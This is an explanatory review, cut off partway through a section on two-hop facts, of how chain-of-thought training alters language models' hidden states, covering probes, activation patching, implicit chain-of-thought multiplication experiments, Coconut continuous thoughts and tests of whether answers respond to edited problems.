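# How chain-of-thought training changes a language model's hidden representations

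## Chain-of-thought training and how hidden states are measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. Developers train them to do this by having them imitate worked solutions or by rewarding steps that end in a correct answer, and this training raises scores in mathematics and programming considerably. Its effect on the inside of the network is harder to establish than its effect on the text. Between reading a question and writing a token, the model computes long vectors of numbers called hidden states. Training might change these vectors a lot or a little, or it might change only how the model uses them.

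How training changes hidden states matters in practice because developers and outside researchers read chains of thought to learn how a model arrived at its answer. How useful that reading is depends on how closely the written steps are linked to the internal states that determine the answer.

### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, first cuts its input into tokens. The cuts often ignore word boundaries: Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. The model looks up a vector for each token and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what is there, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write as

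new state = old state + F(old state),

where F stands for the work of that layer. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. The running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream.

A layer's correction has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", attention lets the state at "of" draw on the states at "Colosseum". A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states of a question are fixed before the model writes the first word of its reply.

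After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again. Each run depends only on the trained weights and the text so far. If the model has written "48" halfway through a long multiplication, that "48" comes back as input and gets its own hidden states, which later positions can attend to. The number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another within a single run, but writing out steps lets the model continue the sequence across runs. A chain of thought is therefore both output and input, which makes it harder to measure.

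### Three ways to train on written steps

The simplest method is imitation. Take a question x, written steps z and an answer y. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) expresses the training target as a product:

P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z).

The model learns to write the steps given the question, and then the answer given both. For 12 × 3, it learns to write 6 + 30 and then 36. If a stronger model wrote the steps, the method is called distillation, and each complete written solution is called a reasoning trace. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists datasets ranging from 1,000 questions with traces, which was enough to train a capable model named s1-32B, to 3.2 million solutions.

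Reinforcement learning on checked answers needs no traces to copy. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied it to a base model, meaning one that had been through pretraining on general text and nothing else, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A fixed rule compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the program against test cases, and a second reward went to attempts that kept the reasoning between the prescribed markers. Training then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

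advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 follow the format, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't affect the update. Nobody grades the individual steps. The objective also has a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but it applies to the probabilities of output tokens and doesn't directly constrain hidden states. With this training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

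DeepSeek trained the better-known DeepSeek-R1 in four stages. It started with a few thousand example conversations, applied reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate about 800,000 selected samples averaging about 5,400 tokens, and then applied reinforcement learning again. It also rewarded the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language, so some of the reward depended on the text of the steps. A difference in hidden states between R1 and its base model therefore doesn't by itself show which of these stages caused it.

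Implicit chain-of-thought training goes the other way and takes the written steps out again. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, illustrate it with 12 × 34, writing all numbers with their digits reversed. The model first learns to produce 8 4 + 0 6 3 (that is, 48 + 360) and then 8 0 4 (408). The trainers delete the first token of the steps and continue training, delete the next, and after six deletions only question and answer remain. At every stage the loss is

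−log P(answer and remaining steps | question).

On this argument, written steps normally teach the model during training and serve as a scratchpad during use, so gradually removing them keeps the teaching but takes away the scratchpad. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model Mistral 7B got 51% right after this training without writing any steps, compared with 38% after training on bare answers and 68% when it could write its steps out. The gain from 38% to 51% must come from the weights and hidden states, since the model wrote no intermediate text.

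### Four instruments

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher fits to hidden states while leaving the model alone. Say the question is whether a model's state at the end of a logic puzzle already carries the solution. The researcher runs the model on thousands of puzzles, saves the state h at the last token of each, and fits a linear map that turns h into one score s(k) for each possible answer k. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities:

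p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), with the sum over all answers j.

Fitting the probe minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(correct answer). A puzzle contributes 0.22 to this average if the probe assigns the correct answer a probability of 80%, and 2.30 if it assigns 10%. The final measure is the probe's accuracy on puzzles held out from fitting.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. Another is the accuracy of the same kind of probe fitted to a network of the same design with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its probe adjusts some input embeddings, so it has a little more freedom than a plain linear probe. On the easiest multiple-choice version of a syllogism task, the probe scored 100% on a pretrained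 model and 57% on the random network, while majority guessing scored 25%. Comparing the probe only with majority guessing would therefore overstate what the pretrained model had learned by 32 points.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a third check, which gives every word a random label so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. The 26-point gap is a better guide to what the hidden states contribute than the 97.2% alone.

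Even a large gap shows only that a probe can extract a property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments in which researchers removed a property from the hidden states after a probe had found it, and the model's performance on its own task did not necessarily fall much. When it didn't, the model had apparently made little use of the property. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a negative result as weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property in the place tested.

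A steering vector tests for use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They averaged the hidden states from just before such moments, averaged the states from the traces as a whole, and subtracted:

v = mean(states before backtracking) − mean(all states).

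Researchers add a multiple of v to the residual stream during generation and count how often the model backtracks. If the count rises, the direction can cause backtracking, which a probe can't establish. But the model may not rely on this direction in normal generation, and adding a large multiple may also produce a hidden state that the model would never reach on its own. The effect must also be compared with that of adding other vectors. Ward and colleagues tried random noise, the overall mean and vectors from other kinds of reasoning step. Even the noise had some effect on how often the model wrote "wait", but their vector had a much larger one.

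The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the final unembedding directly, skipping the remaining layers. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Such readings are easy to over-interpret because the middle layers need not store information in the final layer's format. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. They proposed the tuned lens, which fits a small translation for each layer before applying the unembedding. Both lenses show what a state resembles. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) classes logit-lens readings as representational rather than causal evidence, and therefore pairs them with interventions.

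Activation patching, described by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is such an intervention. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its hidden states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one chosen state with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved state carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Putting a state from a working run into a failing one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary.

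A null result is also hard to interpret here. Lincroft and colleagues seem too quick to conclude from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where a third component fires only if two others are both right, so restoring either one alone changes nothing, although both matter. If either component is enough, breaking one changes nothing because the other still activates the third. Some networks also contain backup components that take over when others are damaged. Every result applies to the prompts in the experiment and may not hold for others.

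### A rotation that changes every number

An invented example shows how these measurements can mislead someone comparing two models. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers. Problems of class A produce the states (1, 0) and (3, 0), and problems of class B produce (0, 1) and (0, 3). A probe with direction (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, so it separates the classes perfectly, with positive scores for A and negative scores for B. A steering vector computed as the difference of the class means, (2, 0) − (0, 2) = (2, −2), points in the same direction as the probe.

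Now training rotates every state by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x).

| Class | State before | Old probe (1, −1) | State after | Old probe (1, −1) | New probe (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | (0, 3) | −3 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| B | (0, 3) | −3 | (−3, 0) | −3 | −3 |

The old probe now gives both classes the same two scores, −1 and −3, so no threshold can do better than chance. A new probe with direction (1, 1) separates A and B perfectly, so training has not destroyed the distinction between them, though a researcher who used only the old probe would report that it had. The distance between any two states is also unchanged. For instance, the states that were at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are now at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the distance between them is still √2.

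This also works in real transformers. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that one can rotate all of a transformer's hidden states without changing its outputs, provided the weights that write to and read from the residual stream are adjusted to match. The proof assumes one common form of normalisation between layers, and the paper shows how to convert networks that use the other.

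Ordinary fine-tuning probably doesn't reorient a model's hidden representations on a large scale, since it starts from the parent's weights and nothing in the training calls for such a change. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to LLaMA 13B and applied it unchanged to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. The lens did about as well on dialogue data as one fitted to Vicuna itself, and it lost at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text. This was only one case of chat tuning, and long reinforcement learning might change the representations more. An easy way to check is to test the old probe on the new model and then fit a new one for comparison.

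### What "the representation changed" can mean

The phrase covers at least four different findings, and the toy example helps to keep them apart.

Training may make more information readable from the hidden states at the end of the question. For example, the states of A and B problems might lie on top of each other before training, so that no probe could tell them apart, and afterwards lie as in the "before" column of the table. To test for this, we can fit a fresh probe to each model at the last token of the question, before either has written anything. A pure rotation of the states would not affect the result, because fresh probes do equally well before and after it.

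The model may also reach different states while it writes. The question states could overlap as much as before, while the trained model's steps lead it to (3, 0) on A problems and (0, 3) on B problems, and the base model's rambling leaves it somewhere in between. Probes at successive points along the chain would detect this difference. Better text alone could produce it, with little or no change in how the network encodes a given text.

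Training may give an existing direction a new use. Suppose both models have the same four hidden states, separable along (1, −1), but a later layer of the trained model responds to that direction by producing "wait". Probe accuracy is identical in the two models, so probing cannot detect the difference. Adding the direction to each model's hidden states and comparing the outputs can detect it. Ward and colleagues report a similar case, in which a direction computed from a base model causes backtracking only in the reasoning model made from it.

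Another possible finding is a change in coordinates or geometry, which are distinct. The rotation changes the coordinates of every state but not the geometry, which is how the states lie relative to one another. Moving (3, 0) to (6, 0) would change the geometry, but the old probe would still work perfectly. Neither kind of change necessarily makes the model better or worse at telling A from B. Of the four findings, this is the easiest to produce and, without further tests, the least informative about reasoning.

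### The same text and the right parent

Two identical copies of a model will have different hidden states at the end of the same question if they read different paragraphs before it, because attention draws on the earlier tokens. The same thing happens when a researcher lets a base model and a reasoning model each write its own chain of thought and then compares their hidden states. The base model may write three lines while the reasoning model writes three pages and often uses the word "wait", so any difference in their hidden states could come from the text alone.

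Researchers can control for differences in text by feeding both models identical text and recording their states as they read it. Ward and colleagues did this with traces that the reasoning model had written. However, the base model would seldom have produced such text, so its states may be unusual. In a fuller design, each model reads both its own text and the other's. Zhang and colleagues ran a partial version of this. For studies of the states a model reaches while writing, the difference in text is part of the effect, and holding the text constant removes that part.

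It is also easy to choose the wrong "before" model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a widely studied distilled model. Zhang and colleagues report the same starting point and describe it as Qwen2.5-7B with further pretraining on mathematics. The distilled model's name omits this extra stage, so Qwen2.5-7B can look like the right baseline, but comparing the two mixes the effect of the reasoning traces with that of a large mathematical corpus. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was also made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by ordinary instruction tuning, so a comparison with it mixes in the effects of that tuning.

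Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, devised statistical tests that use two models' weights to check whether the models began from independent random weights. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with Llemma, which had trained on 750 billion further tokens. But two models trained separately from the same ancestor also test as related, so a before-and-after comparison requires the training record to show that one model was trained from the other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B makes for a cleaner experiment in this respect, because DeepSeek trained it directly from Llama-3.1-8B, the base model to which Ward and colleagues compared it.

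## Multiplication learned from written steps that are gradually removed

Researchers who train their own small models for a comparison don't have to find the right parent model or control for differences in text. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers from scratch on the same multiplication problems. They trained one with written steps that they gradually removed, and the other with only questions and answers. Neither model wrote any steps at test time.

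Deng and colleagues introduced gradual removal, a form of implicit chain-of-thought training, in 2024 as a simpler replacement for an earlier method. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* describes the earlier method, which used a teacher network that wrote out its steps and an emulator that learned to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question. With GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), this method reached 97% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers but only 10% with five digits. Gradual removal raised these figures to 100% and 95%, and reached 99% with nine digits, where the written steps take 246 tokens.

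On seven-digit problems, accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens of the working per epoch (one pass through the training data) instead of 8, or removed them from the end instead of the beginning. It also fell when they kept the optimizer's running statistics after each removal, because removing tokens abruptly changes the loss those statistics describe.

### One architecture, two kinds of training

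Bai and colleagues used a network with 2 layers, each with 4 attention heads (attention operations that run side by side). It was the smallest network in which gradual removal worked, and four digits by four was the simplest multiplication task on which answer-only training failed. They used 80,800 training examples and wrote every number with its last digit first. For 8331 × 5015, the written steps list the partial products 41,655 and 83,310, their sum 124,965, and so on up to the last partial product. The steps have a median length of 46 tokens. Bai and colleagues deleted 8 tokens from the left end in each epoch, so six deletions reduced an example of median length to the question and answer. Training converged after 13 epochs, and the network then solved all 1,000 test problems correctly.

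The answer-only network had the same design, problems and learning rate, but got about 1% of answers right. It predicted 81% of individual digits correctly, and training it for 60 epochs didn't improve on that. A much larger network, with 12 layers and 8 heads, also got about 1% of answers and 80% of digits right when trained only on answers.

The paper's title overstates this result. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on the same task with answers only and ten times as many examples, and it reached 29% accuracy. They also list 95% for MathGLM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that also answers without steps. Evidently, some transformers can learn most of four-digit multiplication without implicit chain-of-thought training. The comparison is still useful because the two small networks were trained on the same problems and only one of them learned the task.

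### What a middle digit depends on

Let a₀ be the last digit of the first number, a₁ the digit before it, and so on, with b for the second number and c for the product. Long multiplication works column by column. Column k adds up every product of two digits whose positions sum to k, and then adds the carry from the column before:

sₖ = sum of aᵢ · bⱼ over all i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

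rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋, with r₋₁ = 0

Here rₖ is the carry, "mod 10" keeps the last digit, and the half-brackets round down. For 12 × 34 the columns are:

| k | Products | sₖ | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits read 408 from bottom to top. The running value ĉₖ ("c-hat") includes everything the earlier columns contribute, so a network that has it can work out the digit and the next carry without returning to earlier products. In a four-digit problem, the fourth digit from the right, c₃, depends on ten products, four in its own column and six that reach it through carries.

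Answer-only training failed on the middle digits. The network learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first and then c₂, but never c₃ to c₆. By then these four digits were the only remaining source of error. Training kept adjusting the weights to reduce it, but the digits' losses stopped falling. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights can't improve.

### Evidence from inside the network

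The researchers first used a method called logit attribution to test which input digits affect which output digits. They replaced one input digit at random and recorded how much the network's score for each output digit changed, using 1,000 samples for every combination of input and output position. In the network trained with gradually removed steps, the middle output digits responded to the earlier input digits as the arithmetic requires. In the network trained only on answers, much of this influence was missing. Because the test changes the input directly, it shows that the input digits causally affect the output scores, but not where in the network this happens.

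The researchers then tried to read ĉₖ from the hidden states with a regression probe, a single fitted vector whose dot product with the hidden state should equal ĉₖ. They applied it in the second layer, after attention and before the multilayer perceptron, at the position where the network predicts cₖ. For c₂ to c₆, the probe's average error was much smaller in the successful network than in the answer-only network. That is the only baseline, since they report no probe on random labels or random weights.

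A two-layer network has little depth for collecting ten products one after another, and the attention patterns suggest that it spreads the work over positions instead. In the first layer, each head at a given position attends to just two digits, and the hidden state at that position stores the result. Heads in the second layer later attend to the positions that store the pairs they need.

The digit c₂ depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁, a₀b₂ and the carry. At the position of b₀, the first layer attended to a₂ and b₀. At b₂, one head attended to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. At c₀, the first layer attended to the pairs a₁b₀ and a₀b₁, which determine most of the carry. Two second-layer heads read from these positions when the network predicted c₂. Bai and colleagues call this an attention tree, and one can reconstruct a similar tree for every output digit from the attention maps. They offer only possible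 explanations for how the network obtains a₀b₀, which is a small gap. A larger weakness is that their account describes where attention goes on average. They report no activation patching of the stored pairs to test whether the output digits depend on them.

What a first-layer head stores isn't literally a product. If it puts a share α of its attention on aᵢ and the rest on bⱼ, its output is approximately

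α · Aᵢ + (1 − α) · Bⱼ,

where Aᵢ and Bⱼ are the vectors that the head computes from the two digits. Ten possible values for each digit give 100 such sums. The set of all sums of one element from each of two sets is known as a Minkowski sum. With α = 0.8, the 100 points form ten clusters, one for each value of aᵢ, and inside each cluster the ten values of bⱼ form a smaller copy of the same arrangement. Plots of the head outputs show nested clusters of this kind. But a weighted sum only identifies the two digits, so a later nonlinear step, presumably in the multilayer perceptron, still has to turn "3 and 4" into 12. Bai and colleagues write that the heads implement partial products, which runs the two steps together.

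They also studied how the network represents a single digit. For each of 1,000 validation examples, they multiplied the final hidden state by the embeddings of the ten digits, which gives ten numbers, one for each n from 0 to 9. They then fitted these numbers with six functions of n:

1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ.

Apart from the constant, these functions repeat every 10, 5 or 2 steps, which suits a calculation that keeps only the last digit of ĉₖ. This is a Fourier encoding, built from waves of a few fixed frequencies. The fit's median R², the share of variance it explains, was 0.99 for the final hidden states, 0.95 for the output weights of the last multilayer perceptron and 0.84 for the digit embeddings.

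However, six coefficients can fit ten points fairly well by chance. On random numbers, the same fit would explain about 56% of the variance on average, because it covers five of the nine dimensions left after subtracting the mean. By that standard, an R² of 0.84 is moderate and 0.99 is strong. A second fit that adds the remaining frequencies reaches an R² of 1, as it would for any ten numbers.

In a three-dimensional plot of the final hidden states at c₂, the ten digits are at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The term (−1)ⁿ separates even digits from odd ones, and the two terms with n/5 arrange each group in a pentagon. Digits that differ by 5 have the same position on their pentagons, so 0 lines up with 5, and 2 with 7. The same plot for the answer-only network has no obvious pattern.

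### A control without written steps

Each of these comparisons sets a network that can multiply against one that can't. Any network that succeeds might contain a readable ĉₖ or a prism of digits, whatever its training. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a third network, again with two layers, that never saw a written step. They attached a small linear regression to each of two second-layer heads and added its error to the usual loss:

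L = L(tokens) + λ · average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)².

Here zₖ is the regression's output at the position of cₖ, the average runs over all eight output digits and both heads, and λ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. Adding this loss, which trains the network to have the running value available when it is needed, raised accuracy to 99%.

The third network formed a similar attention tree in its first layer. The researchers note that, unlike the network trained with steps, it also had a second-layer head that attended to all the digits needed for cₖ at once. They compared the two networks by inspecting attention maps and report no Fourier analysis of the third network, so the two may be more or less similar than the maps suggest.

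A two-layer network can represent the solution, and training can find it without any written reasoning. Training on answers alone provided no target for the intermediate values. The written steps provided targets as tokens by spelling out partial products and running sums, and the auxiliary loss provided one as a number. On this task, the steps seem to have helped because they provided targets for the intermediate values, not because they were text.

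In the control, someone who already knew the algorithm chose ĉₖ as the target. Nobody can write down an equivalent number for most word problems, so written steps are a much more general way to supply intermediate targets. The control doesn't show how much the gradual removal of steps contributed to the particular tree that the first network learned.

A mathematical result on a simpler task supports the same explanation. In the parity task, the input is a row of n values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, whose positions the network has to discover. Finding only some of the positions doesn't improve accuracy. If k is 8, for example, the product of the values at seven of the positions matches the answer exactly half the time. When k grows in proportion to n, gradient-based training on answers alone provably can't beat guessing if the number of examples grows only polynomially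 in n.

The written steps multiply values in pairs. For k = 8, they give four products of two values, then two products of four, then the answer. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a transformer can learn parity from polynomially many examples while these steps are removed one level at a time. The transformer needs log₂ k layers and log₂ k training stages, or three of each for k = 8, and each layer takes over one level of the products. The proof uses a heavily simplified transformer in which attention depends only on position, the multilayer perceptron is fixed, and the attention mask follows the levels of the problem. Training takes a single gradient step per stage. In a related experiment in which 9 of 20 inputs mattered, *Learning through Internalization* (2026) found that attention gradually concentrated on the relevant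 positions as training removed the steps.

### From deleted steps to continuous thoughts

Deleting the written steps also removes the extra runs through the network that produced them. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) restored these runs without the text. Their method, Coconut (chain of continuous thought), takes the final hidden state at one position and feeds it in directly as the input vector for the next, without choosing a token in between. They call such a state a continuous thought.

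The training schedule follows Deng and colleagues. It begins with full written steps, and stage k replaces the first k steps with continuous thoughts, one or two per step depending on the task. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought has to help predict later text but doesn't have to encode the step it replaces. Gradients can pass back through the whole chain of thoughts because the model doesn't choose a token between one thought and the next.

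Hao and colleagues also introduced a test called ProsQA. Each problem lists made-up statements of the form "Every A is a B", which together form a graph of one-way links, and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to. Only one can be reached by following the links, in at most six steps, and many branches lead nowhere. They trained GPT-2 on this task and on GSM8K in several ways:

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
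|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the gradual schedule | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradual schedule with no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Gradual schedule with pause tokens for thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On ProsQA, Coconut scores almost 20 points higher than written steps. The gap varies between runs. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) repeated the training and got 99% on the validation problems with Coconut and 85.3% with written steps. The last rows of the table show that the gradual schedule accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Removing the thoughts lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing them with identical pause tokens, which carry no information from one step to the next, lowers it by less than half a point. Continuous thoughts matter more on GSM8K, where accuracy is 12.5 points higher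 with them than with the schedule alone.

Hao and colleagues nevertheless interpreted the thoughts on ProsQA as a breadth-first search, which follows several branches at once before settling on one. In their example, the model's most likely category had a probability of 0.33 after one thought, but after two thoughts the model gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a model that was trained on the gradual schedule with learned pause tokens and so had no continuous thoughts to search with. That model scored 95.4%, against 98.0% for their Coconut model.

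Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts from the trained models. Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, while its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Strongly amplifying certain directions in the ProsQA thoughts did change answers, but the model had another way of solving the problems. A search pattern decoded from the thoughts is therefore weak evidence about how the model gets its answer.

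Several later methods give the hidden steps more guidance or produce them in a different way. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI takes a model that reasons in continuous states and trains its hidden states to match those of a teacher that writes out its steps. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training target for each hidden step. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reasoning model's weights fixed and trains a separate small network to produce latent vectors for it in one pass. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a budget of 512 tokens, this method averaged 44.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for a prompt that skips the reasoning. Most of the evidence on feeding hidden states back into a model comes from small models. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) gives the usual range as GPT-2 to about 2 billion parameters.

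### Accuracy rises while responsiveness falls

If a model solves ProsQA by following links, changing a decisive link should change its answer. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested this throughout training. They rewrote one statement in a problem so that the correct answer switched from category A to category B, and a search program confirmed that A was now unreachable and B reachable. This worked for 405 of the 500 test problems. In the others, a second route to A survived any single change. Their measure, counterfactual responsiveness, is

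P(answer B on the edited problem | answer A on the original).

It leaves out problems that the model got wrong to begin with. For Coconut on GPT-2, accuracy and responsiveness moved in opposite directions:

| Epoch | Steps replaced by thoughts | Accuracy on originals | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 54% | 79% |
| 10 | 1 | 68% | 72% |
| 15 | 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 16 | 3 | 84% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 91% | 28% |
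| 30 | 5 | 97% | 20% |
| 48 | 6 | 97% | 17% |

By epoch 48, the model answered 391 of the 405 original problems correctly and kept the old answer after the edit in 326 of them. At the checkpoints with the best validation scores, responsiveness was 73% for a model that wrote its steps, 4% for CODI and 0.3% for an answer-only model. CODI was unresponsive from the start of training, while Coconut became less responsive as training went on. Coconut's largest single drop, 31 points, came when training switched from two thoughts to three, which removed the last written step from three-step problems.

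Jin and colleagues tested whether adding a third thought caused the drop in responsiveness by holding the model at two thoughts for six extra epochs. Responsiveness stayed level during the delay and fell once the third thought was added. It fell similarly in two more runs with different random seeds and in a run with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters. Edits alone didn't confuse the model. On 345 problems that also allowed an edit that left the answer unchanged, accuracy at epoch 48 was 96.8% after those edits and 20.9% after edits that changed the answer. This control is weaker than it looks, because a model that ignored every edit would also pass it.

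The influence of the thoughts declined as well. Replacing all of them with random noise of the same size changed 13.9% of answers at epoch 6 and none at epoch 48. But continuous thoughts don't always lose influence during training. On GSM8K problems with open-ended numerical answers, the share of answers that noise changed rose over training from 64% to 87%. When the researchers rewrote the same problems as a choice between two answers and trained a separate model on them, the share fell from 32% to 10%. A two-way choice may be easier to get right without the intermediate calculation, though the two models also differed in other ways.

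One of their remedies resembles the auxiliary loss for multiplication. When training removed a written step, they gave the thought that replaced it its own target, the first token of the category the step would have reached. Runs that did this from the first thought onwards ended with 30% responsiveness, compared with 10% under an otherwise equal schedule, and had higher accuracy. Their responsiveness was still far below that of the model that writes its steps. Giving each thought a target and also mixing in earlier examples with some steps still written produced 96% accuracy and 28% responsiveness.

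*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) identifies a shortcut that could explain the unresponsive answers. In ProsQA graphs, the correct category tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one, so a model can often choose correctly by comparing the two counts. The edits of Jin and colleagues always add a link into B and usually remove one from A, so a model that relied on the counts would be even more likely to stay with A. Their Coconut model's behaviour is consistent with this shortcut, but nobody has yet shown that the model used it.

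Cheng and Zhang trained five small four-layer networks from scratch on 400,000 problems with three to six steps, and tested them on problems with seven to twelve. Networks that answered directly or after pause tokens relied on the link counts. The network that wrote out proofs chose its first step partly by similar local cues. It did well on the short problems but worst on the long ones. Two networks with continuous thoughts did best, although they had seen no written steps. Coconut, by contrast, failed without its gradual schedule. That experiment used only 17,886 training examples and started from a pretrained GPT-2.

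In one of the two, the network had no access to the question while answering, so the answer could draw only on the thoughts. Cheng and Zhang swapped links at different depths of the graph and transplanted thoughts between the two versions of a problem. Changes close to the starting point affected the answer through early thoughts, and deeper changes only through later ones, as expected from a step-by-step search. Just 8 of the 20 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons reproduced 90.9% of the full network's choices on long problems. Continuous thoughts can evidently carry a real search when the network is forced to rely on them. It is unknown whether this extends beyond tiny networks and artificial graphs.

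For pretrained models, results from late 2026 are mixed. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that on ProsQA, categories deeper in the graph tend to gain probability at later thoughts, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is another decodable pattern, and Aswal and colleagues found such patterns without any recurrence.

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, compress written steps into a small set of vectors and train a model to generate such vectors from the question. In one of their best configurations on GSM8K, a separate decoder turned the vectors into written reasoning with the right answer 61.3% of the time, but the model answered correctly from them 50.7% of the time. The decoder may repair some errors as it writes its reasoning token by token, but part of the gap probably comes from information in the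 vectors that the model doesn't use.

An experiment in *CALR* (2026) shows that removing hidden steps is not enough to test whether a model reasons in them. In a latent reasoner called RoT, removing or randomising the latent vectors cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem left it at 42%, and using one constant set of vectors gave 43%. The model needed something in those positions to answer, but it made almost no use of what the vectors contained about the problem.

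## Two-hop facts learned with and without the written middle step

Gradual removal takes away the written steps before the test, but most reasoning models still write theirs. Researchers can study how training on steps affects these models by using two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. For example, if Anna's dentist is Dr Weber and Dr Weber's brother is Tom, the answer to "Who is the brother of Anna's dentist?" is Tom. Dr Weber is the bridge entity, which ends the first fact, begins the second and doesn't appear in the question. Transformers that have learned both facts often get such questions wrong when they have to answer immediately.

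In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained one small transformer to answer two-hop questions directly and another to write the bridge, the answer to the first hop, before the final answer.

### Familiar and unseen combinations

Their artificial world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own token. Every entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 facts. The model is a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers, trained from scratch. In both versions it learns every fact on its own, in the form "Anna, dentist → Weber". It also trains on two-hop questions, in one of two forms:

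- answer only: Anna, dentist, brother → Tom
- written bridge: Anna, dentist, brother → Weber, Tom

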